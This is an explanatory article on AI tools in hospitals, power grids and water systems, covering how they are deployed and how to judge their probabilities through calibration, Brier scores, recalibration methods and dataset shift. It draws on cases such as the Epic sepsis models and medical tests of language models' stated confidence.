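# Calibration, oversight and accountability for AI in medicine, energy and infrastructure

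## Where AI is used in medicine, energy and infrastructure, and how it can fail

Hospitals, electricity companies and the operators of water and transport networks use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict events, recommend responses to staff and, in some cases, control equipment directly. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. Some of it uses older statistical or mathematical optimisation methods that are now also called AI. The tools range in complexity from those that put a single risk score in a patient's record to those that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read and write ordinary text.

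A mistake by any of these tools can injure someone or damage a machine. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can harm people, property or the environment. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists power-grid controls, water treatment, train braking and diagnostic assistance as examples. It defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use.

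### Tools that predict, advise and act

The tools can be sorted by how much people do between the tool's output and a physical change. A tool that predicts gives an estimate, such as a risk score or a demand forecast, and people decide what to do with it. A tool that advises suggests a diagnosis or an action, such as opening a switch, and a person accepts or rejects it. A tool that acts changes a dose or a setpoint (the target value a machine holds) by itself while people monitor it.

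*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86 percent used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. The figures are self-reported and come from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered.

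Medical advice from language models is newer and its value less settled. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often see patients without a senior colleague to consult. They typed their notes as usual, and for half of them a language model checked the notes in the background and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial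 therefore did not establish a benefit to patients, though expert reviewers rated the notes written with the model more highly and found no sign of harm. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and newer models had overtaken it by the time the results appeared. A clinician told the broadcaster in July 2026 that she had used the tool a few months before, so it seems to have stayed in use after the trial.

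The hybrid closed-loop system for type 1 diabetes, or artificial pancreas, is the medical tool that acts on its own. *Artificial pancreas transforming lives of thousands of children and young people*, from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, describes its three parts: a sensor that measures glucose continuously, an insulin pump, and an algorithm that uses the readings to adjust the pump. The algorithm need not involve machine learning, but the system belongs here because it changes a drug dose without waiting for anyone's approval. According to NHS England's *Thousands more people with type 1 diabetes to get artificial pancreas* (2024), local health services in England have been identifying eligible patients since April 2024. Two years into the rollout, The Diabetes Times' *World-first NHS artificial pancreas rollout helps children with diabetes* put use among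 children with the condition in England and Wales at 73 percent. NICE's *From surviving to thriving* gives the same figure from provisional audit data, though their starting levels differ (43 and 36 percent).

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. European operators hold the frequency of the alternating current at 50 hertz. It falls when consumption exceeds generation, because the spinning generators slow down, and rises when generation exceeds consumption. If it strays too far, equipment disconnects to protect itself and customers can lose supply. Control room staff therefore forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, schedule power stations to fit, and correct any remaining gap by calling on reserve capacity at short notice. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* lists forecasting, scheduling and dispatch among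 the room's tasks, along with restoring service quickly after a fault. Operators must also keep the flow on every line within its limit and plan so that the grid would survive the sudden loss of any one major component (the N-1 rule). When a line is heading for overload, they can pay power stations in different places to change their output (redispatch), or open and close switches in substations to route the power another way.

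Britain's grid operator, NESO, uses a machine-learning tool called Quartz Solar to forecast solar output. The tool combines satellite images with weather data to predict output up to 36 hours ahead, and staff use the forecasts to decide how much reserve to hold, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. The control room was routinely using the tool by November 2025, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). NESO estimates that the tool saves about £30 million a year. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that built it, claims in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that the tool halved large errors. Neither figure comes from an outside evaluator.

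The Dutch grid operator TenneT has deployed a tool that recommends switching actions for the next day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it works on a part of the grid with nine controllable substations. The software calculates the flows for every switch arrangement in scope, discards those that would overload a line, and searches the rest for schedules that trade lower loading against fewer switching operations. It uses optimisation without machine learning. Relatively simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. However, the developers found that a fresh set of schedules every day would be too much for the operators, who must understand an unfamiliar arrangement before they dare to use it. The first deployment therefore offered a fixed shortlist, which the developers revise about once a month. *Power Grid Topology Control*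 (2026) calls the tool the first of its kind in real control rooms. In May 2026, Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut presented a faster related tool in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. It was then on trial at two European grid operators.

Swissgrid, Switzerland's national grid operator, uses software called the Optimizer to select and activate balancing power automatically. It entered productive operation between January and May 2025. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the Optimizer began as an advisory tool, but control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use, then made the tool automatic. Operators now check its results regularly. Steiner works in Swissgrid's communications department and gives no error rates, so his account is limited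 evidence of how well the Optimizer performs.

The National Academies report lists potential uses of machine learning in water and transport. Machine learning could anticipate rush-hour congestion or the extent of a flood, advise on evacuations and levee management, and reroute traffic or change the direction of lanes. The report names no operator that has put these uses into routine service.

### Why physical uses are harder

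People can usually recover a message that a spam filter wrongly blocks, but they cannot reverse an insulin overdose once the pump has delivered it. The harm from sending home a seriously ill child or burning out a transformer can also be irreversible, though someone may have time to intervene before it occurs.

That interval is often short. Westerbeck and Hilfrich, who work for the grid company Elia Group, report that German operators typically take about 45 minutes to choose switching actions manually, and that Belgian operators aim for less than 30. Software must therefore deliver its results within 15 minutes to leave time for human review. The tool meets that limit partly by skipping two safety calculations, on short circuits and on dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down after a disturbance), and relying on the operators who review its output to run them where necessary.

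AI tools can also fail in rare, severe events. A forecasting tool that is accurate on 364 days of the year and useless during an ice storm on the remaining day can still have a high average score. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that grid AI could make erratic decisions in a disaster or other emergency that its training data represent poorly. Its researchers also simulated a power grid while increasing the number of operators with AI. The grid performed well up to a point, but then its performance began to slip because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of moves, which those without it struggled to understand. This result comes from a simulation in a working paper, so it is little guide to when a real grid would reach that point, but testing each tool on its own would not reveal this kind of failure.

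Finally, AI tools are seldom used in the same place their data came from. The National Academies report describes a drone-racing controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily. Hospitals differ from one another much more than the two versions of the track did, and many do not check how those differences affect their models. Healthcare Dive, citing a study in *Health Affairs*, reports that 61 percent of US hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on the hospital's own data.

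### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A tool can stop being useful in a new setting even if it detects the condition as well as before. For example, a hypothetical tool flags patients who are developing a dangerous infection. Its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the infection whom it flags, is 80 percent. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the infection whom it does not flag, is 90 percent. The *base rate* is the share of all patients who have the infection. On a general ward with a base rate of 2 percent, 1,000 patients divide up as follows.

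| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Tool stays silent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, which here is 16 out of 114, or 14 percent. In an intensive care unit where 10 percent of patients have the infection, the same tool would produce 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, raising the positive predictive value to 47 percent. If only one patient in a thousand had the infection, the value would fall below 1 percent.

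The same arithmetic applies to a tool that warns of burst water mains or failing transformers. The rarer the event, the larger the share of alerts that are false, unless specificity is extremely high. A supplier who quotes only sensitivity and specificity has therefore not told the buyer what share of the alerts staff receive will be false. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the buyer may prefer to accept more false alarms where a miss means a death or a blackout.

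### Confidence, oversight and responsibility

Three parties are involved whenever such a tool goes wrong. The *developer* builds and supplies it, the *deploying organisation* puts it to use, and the *front-line user* acts on its output. For the British solar forecast, these are Open Climate Fix, NESO and the control-room engineer. The developer and the deploying organisation can be the same body. Swissgrid built its Optimizer in-house, and Chang and colleagues found that half of the US hospitals with predictive AI used some models they had developed themselves. More often the two are separate, and 80 percent of those hospitals used models from the supplier of their health-record software.

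Whether a tool deserves trust depends on three questions. The first is whether its stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that when it gives an event a 20 percent chance, the event happens in about one in five cases. The second is whether a person can notice an error and change the outcome in time. The third is who is accountable for any harm if nobody does.

In a sample of cases from the Kenyan trial, the clinicians' judgement was often less reliable than the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, and the experts rated 92 percent of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts judged that 72 percent of these decisions on whether to follow the advice were not justified.

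A hypothetical case shows how the three questions differ. A water utility buys a tool that estimates, each evening, the chance that chlorine in the pipes will fall below the safe minimum overnight. Two years of records show that its estimates are sound. For example, chlorine ran low on about one in ten of the nights it put at 10 percent. The utility has set the alarm to sound at 20 percent. One night the tool gives 10 percent, so the alarm stays silent, but the chlorine runs low and forty people fall ill. The tool's stated confidence was right, but nobody caught the danger because the operator on duty had no alarm to respond to. A routine water sample at midnight would have caught it even if the tool's percentages had been meaningless.

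Neither version settles who pays. The developer had suggested the 20 percent alarm setting in its manual, the utility adopted it without examining it, and the operator was covering two plants that night. A contract might require the developer to pay all of the forty people's compensation, but that would not change the alarm setting.

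## How to tell whether an AI's probabilities are right

A single night of low chlorine could not show whether the water utility's tool was right to put the chance at 10 percent. Checking a probability takes a collection of forecasts and a record of what followed each one. A tool is calibrated when its stated chances match how often the outcome follows. In symbols, with Y = 1 when the outcome occurs:

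P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p, for every p

*Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) defines moderate calibration this way. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, place it between looser and stricter versions. Mean calibration requires only that the average stated probability match the overall frequency of the outcome. Weak calibration also requires that the probabilities are, on average, neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Strong calibration requires agreement for every combination of the model's inputs, which they regard as practically unachievable.

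A tool can be well calibrated and still be useless. If 2 percent of a ward's patients develop an infection, a tool that gives every patient a 2 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use it to decide which patients to watch.

### Why good ranking is not enough

Discrimination, the ability to score cases with the outcome above cases without it, is separate from calibration. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

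AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are all too high or all too low. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the new figures would withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk.

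*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better. But it overestimated their risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a risk of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, so a health service that chose its model by AUROC would treat almost twice as many men.

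*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models, and all of them reached an AUROC of 1.00. One still had a specificity of only 0.39, with false alarms for 14 of the 23 people without the disease in a test set of 61. It ranked everyone with the disease above everyone without it, but most of its probabilities were above the decision threshold. The test was small and very easy, so it is poor evidence about kidney models in general.

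Developers often report only how well a model ranks cases. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that had reached clinical use and found a calibration check during development for 32 percent of them. The record is somewhat better in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of AI for intensive care patients with sepsis and extracted an AUROC, a measure of ranking, from 64 of them, but only 38 reported calibration.

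### Measuring calibration

Suppose a water company uses a tool to estimate the chance that each of 1,000 ageing pumps will fail within a year. For simplicity, the tool gives only three different values. A year later, the company counts the failures.

| Stated chance of failure | Pumps | Failures | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 63 | 9% |
| 6% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

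A *reliability diagram*, or calibration plot, shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. Here the two low values lie above the diagonal and the high value lies below it, as happens when a tool is overconfident and its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1.

In practice, AI tools usually give a different probability to nearly every case, so analysts must group similar probabilities or draw a smoothed curve. The result depends on the grouping, and with few cases it mostly reflects chance. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without.

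The calibration slope and intercept summarise the most common errors. To obtain them, an analyst converts each stated probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression to the outcomes:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × (stated log odds)

The *calibration slope* is b. It should be 1, and a lower value means the probabilities are too extreme. The pump tool's slope is about 0.5. The *calibration intercept* is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the tool underestimates risk on average. The pump tool's intercept is positive because 178 pumps failed, while its probabilities add up to only 109.

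In a test of ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the AUROC (0.91) and slope (0.93) were good, but the intercept was 0.81. The odds of malignancy were therefore about 2.2 times (e^0.81) what the model predicted, so a predicted risk of 10 percent meant an actual risk of about 20 percent. The *Calibration* paper describes a coronary disease model with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 among patients in Innsbruck, so its risks were too high on average and too extreme. Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee a good calibration curve, because errors in different parts of the range can cancel out.

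The *Brier score* compares each probability directly with what happened. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose the true chance of an outcome is q and the tool gives p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q). The score is therefore lowest exactly when p = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*, because a developer cannot expect to improve the score by reporting anything except the true probability. The logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper, and it penalises near-certainty in a wrong prediction much more heavily. The share of correct classifications is not strictly proper. With a cut-off at 50 percent, the true probabilities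 do earn the best expected score, but many wrong ones earn it too, because a prediction of 51 percent gets the same credit as one of 99 percent. With a cut-off at 10 percent, wrong probabilities can even score better than the true ones.

The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, and a short derivation separates them. In a group of cases with stated probability p and observed frequency o, the average squared error is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all the groups, and comparing each o with the overall frequency, gives

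Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability*, despite its name, measures miscalibration. It is the average of (p − o)². *Resolution* measures how well a tool separates risky cases from safe ones. It is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency times one minus itself, which no tool can change. For the pumps, the score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.011 − 0.038 + 0.146 = 0.119. Perfect calibration would reduce it only to 0.108, because most of the score comes from failures that the tool cannot predict.

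The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores misleading for rare events. A tool that gives everyone the base rate scores 0.25 when half the cases have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a model for 18 respiratory pathogens had an average Brier score of 0.084, only slightly better than the 0.085 from giving every patient each pathogen's base rate. The model's average calibration slope was 0.41. A scaled Brier score corrects for the base rate by dividing the model's score by that of the base-rate guess and subtracting the result from 1.

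Machine-learning papers most often report *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts cases into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For the pumps, the ECE is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.099, or about ten percentage points. With all the pumps in one bin, the overestimates would offset some of the underestimates, and the ECE for the same tool would fall to 0.069.

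Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a bin holds 20 cases whose true risk is the stated 10 percent. By chance, the observed frequency will differ from 10 percent by about five percentage points on average. With 2,000 cases, the average difference is about half a point. Because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up rather than cancel out, so a perfectly calibrated model tested on few cases will appear miscalibrated.

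### When a probability should trigger action

Whether a wrong probability matters depends on what people do with it. Let H be the harm of acting needlessly and B the benefit of acting when needed, both compared with doing nothing. If the true probability is p, acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

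If a needless pump overhaul costs £5,000 and a needed one saves a net £45,000, the company should overhaul every pump whose risk exceeds 5,000/50,000, or 10 percent. Conversely, surgeons who offer advanced surgery once the chance of ovarian cancer reaches 10 percent are treating the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. When the ADNEX researchers consulted clinicians from several countries, the clinicians considered thresholds from 5 to 40 percent reasonable, so the right threshold is partly a value judgement.

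With a 10 percent threshold, the overconfident pump tool leads the company to overhaul only the 100 pumps it rates at 90 percent. The 200 pumps it rates at 6 percent have a true risk of 20 percent. Overhauling them would have saved £1.8 million (40 × £45,000) and wasted £800,000 (160 × £5,000), so leaving them alone costs the company £1 million. The tool's other errors cost nothing here, because the true risks of 9 percent and 75 percent are on the same side of the threshold as its estimates. If the company were instead deciding whether to scrap pumps, with a threshold of 80 percent, overconfidence at the top of the range would lead it to scrap pumps with a true risk of only 75 percent.

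*Net benefit* applies the same weights to a whole model. It is the share of all cases that are correct alerts, minus H/B times the share that are false alerts. At the 10 percent threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, 414 with malignant and 164 with benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving everyone advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that approach, the model spared 296 women a needless operation but missed 20 cancers. At nine to one, missing those cancers counts as much as 180 needless operations, so the gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 needless operations, much less than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest.

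The threshold formula assumes that the probabilities are right. Rothblum and Yona (2022) point out in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* that some miscalibration is unavoidable in practice, so it remains unclear how to choose a threshold when the probabilities may be wrong.

### Correcting the probabilities

If a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, the organisation using it can often keep the model and correct its probabilities. The organisation collects past cases, with their outcomes, from where the model is used and fits a rule that converts each of the model's probabilities into a corrected one.

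The smallest correction adds one constant to the log odds. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames blood vessels. Its developers had deliberately over-represented aneurysms in the training data, and the model predicted about 18 times as many as occurred. Adding the constant made the predicted total match the observed total and lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The calibration slope stayed at 0.94, because a constant cannot change it, and the model still overestimated the highest risks.

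*Platt scaling* fits both a constant and a multiplier, using the same regression that yields the calibration slope. *Temperature scaling* uses only a divisor, T, for the log odds. Dividing log odds by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so the pump tool with T = 2 is easy to correct by hand:

| Stated chance | Odds | Square root of odds | Corrected chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
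| 1% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 9% | 9% |
| 6% | 0.064 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 75% | 75% |

The company would now overhaul the 200 pumps it had missed. The match is close because the example uses convenient numbers and tests the correction on the data that produced it. In practice, the company should test the correction on pumps it left out of the fitting.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises. Suppose three groups of equal size have stated risks of 10, 20 and 30 percent and observed frequencies of 8, 18 and 14 percent. The last two frequencies are out of order, so the method averages them and gives both groups 16 percent. It can fit almost any rising curve, but with few cases it also fits chance fluctuations, so Platt scaling is safer when data are scarce.

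None of these methods adds information about which cases are risky. The pump tool's AUROC is 0.75 before and after temperature scaling. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX with a method similar to Platt scaling, every strictly proper measure improved. But the share of correct classifications at the 10 percent threshold fell markedly because more women with benign tumours were now above the threshold, so anyone who judged the recalibration by that share would have rejected it.

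Recalibrating a model changes its scores, so a threshold chosen for the old scores no longer applies. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening tool, has cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.56 on its raw scores, but its screening thresholds after Platt scaling are 0.035 and 0.056. A clinic that installed the calibrated version and left the alert at 0.50 would flag almost nobody.

### Right overall, wrong for a group

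Calibration compares a stated probability with the average outcome across all the cases given that probability, so a model can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors for particular groups. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 10 percent risk of a complication, and 100 of them have it. The point on the reliability diagram is exactly on the diagonal. But the complication occurs in 40 of the 800 patients with healthy kidneys (5 percent) and 60 of the 200 with kidney disease (30 percent). If treatment is worthwhile above a 15 percent risk, doctors who rely on the model will fail to treat all 200 patients with kidney disease, who should have been treated.

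Recalibrating on all 1,000 patients would change nothing, because the average is already right. The hospital has to draw a separate diagram for each group, then either recalibrate the model for each group or add kidney disease to its inputs. Van Calster and colleagues plotted ADNEX's calibration separately by menopausal status, and they suggest such checks even for characteristics the model does not use.

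Checking calibration in each extra group requires enough data from that group. The 200 patients with kidney disease had only 60 complications, well short of the suggested minimum of 200 complications, and dividing them again by age or sex would leave too few to judge. A hospital can therefore check the groups it has reason to worry about, but it cannot show that a model is calibrated for everyone.

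### Language models' stated confidence

When asked how sure it is, a language model will answer with a number. The most recent medical test of these numbers is *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, in which Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they prompted the model again to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

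| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

All six models have newer successors. GPT-4o, the model in the Kenyan trial, was the worst calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

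With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90 percent of the time would have an ECE of more than 0.02 by chance. Boie and colleagues equate an ECE of 0.10 with confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, which does not follow. A model that always rated its certainty at 95 percent and was right 85 percent of the time would have an ECE of 0.10 and be wrong in 15 percent of cases. A model that always rated its certainty at 80 percent and was right 90 percent of the time would have the same ECE because it was underconfident.

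Tests of older models found that stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on a Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o expressed high confidence in 165 of its 166 correct answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 also expressed high confidence in about 94 percent of their wrong answers. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) examined models' explanations of scan reports for patients and found that the correlation between a model's certainty and its accuracy never exceeded 0.124. Grok presented all of its worst-rated errors with high confidence, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o mini and 62 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

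Developers can read the probability that a model assigns internally to the text of its answer instead of asking the model how confident it is. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found that this gave better (lower) Brier scores than stated confidence for every model they tested, though GPT-4o's score was only slightly better, at 0.09 against 0.10. All the models tended to be overconfident, especially the small ones.

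Larger models are not reliably better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and measured their confidence by sampling each model's answers repeatedly. The largest InternVL3 model was much better calibrated than the smaller ones, but the larger LLaVA-NeXT model was worse calibrated than the smaller one. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 100 percent but was right 80 percent of the time. Changing the wording of the prompt did not reliably help.

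Temperature scaling reduces calibration error, but the corrected confidence may still be a poor guide to which answers are right. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, applied it to the internal probabilities of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-7B. Before correction, Qwen was more than 99 percent confident on 69 percent of the English questions and got about a third of those wrong. Scaling cut the ECE from 0.24–0.49 to 0.04–0.07. However, Jais's corrected confidence was close to chance level for almost every question, and the AUROC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones was 0.60 at best. Qwen's confidence was more useful on the English questions, where keeping only the most confident fifth of answers cut the error rate from 44 to 10 percent.

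All of these tests used medical material, mostly from exams with a fixed list of options. They don't show how reliable a language model's confidence is when a grid engineer asks whether a switching plan is safe. The engineer's company could measure this by logging the model's answers and confidence on the company's own questions and having specialists mark each answer right or wrong. If the model is right nine times in ten, the company would need about 2,000 marked answers to collect the 200 errors that a reliability diagram requires.

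## Why a calibrated model goes wrong in a new hospital or a later year

A reliability diagram is evidence about the patients whose records went into it. An unchanged model's probabilities can still be wrong at another hospital, or at the same hospital five years later. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. *Drift* is dataset shift that builds up over time.

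The best-documented example is a pair of sepsis models from Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts Epic's share of the inpatient market at 41 percent. Both models read each patient's record every 15 minutes and produce a score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

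### The first version

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Epic's documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

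According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. But the model was already missing two in three cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more.

Later tests gave similar or worse results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that version 1, in two Houston emergency departments, warned of 15 percent of sepsis cases within the six hours before onset. For half of the sepsis patients who had an alert, it came only after the sepsis had begun.

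### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2, released in 2022, uses a more flexible machine-learning method, and Epic lets each health system refit the model to data from its own past patients (*localisation*). By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had localised version 2 of the model. For each system, they found the score that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases and calculated the model's performance at that threshold.

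| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Michigan's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, can be calculated from the three figures above it. Of 10,000 patients, 410 have sepsis, and the model flags 60 percent of them, or 246. It also wrongly flags 17 percent of the 9,590 without sepsis, or 1,630. So 246 of the 1,876 alerts are correct, or 13 percent.

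MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct.

The row of thresholds shows that the same score means different things in different places. Michigan would catch well under 60 percent of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would receive many more false alarms if it used Michigan's 14. Localisation did not remove this difference, and because of it the four systems run somewhat different models under one name. The score is also not a probability, so a hospital has to work out what each score means for its own patients before it can weigh the harm of a needless response against the benefit of a timely one.

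The 60 percent figure also overstates the share of all sepsis cases caught. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so catching 60 percent of the rest means catching about 42 percent of the total.

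Version 2 was nevertheless better than version 1 at every site. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 percent of its alerts were correct.

### One patient, many alerts

These figures count each patient once, but staff may receive several alerts about the same person. For example, a model might raise a false alarm on each of a patient's first five days in hospital, then a correct alert on the sixth, two hours before sepsis begins. Counting by patient records this as one success and no failures, even though five of the six alerts the nurse answered were false.

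Wong and colleagues therefore also judged each score separately, counting an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within a set time. With a 12-hour limit, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counted, they would have to deal with 4 to 8.

A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one when evaluated by patient, compared with an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts when evaluated by prediction.

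Part of the gap comes from how the researchers selected scores for the patient count. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a much smaller drop in AUROC, from 0.89 to 0.84, at Mass General Brigham, another Massachusetts health system. Unlike the Boston-area hospitals, Mass General Brigham had localised the model. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, so giving higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the model's AUROC.

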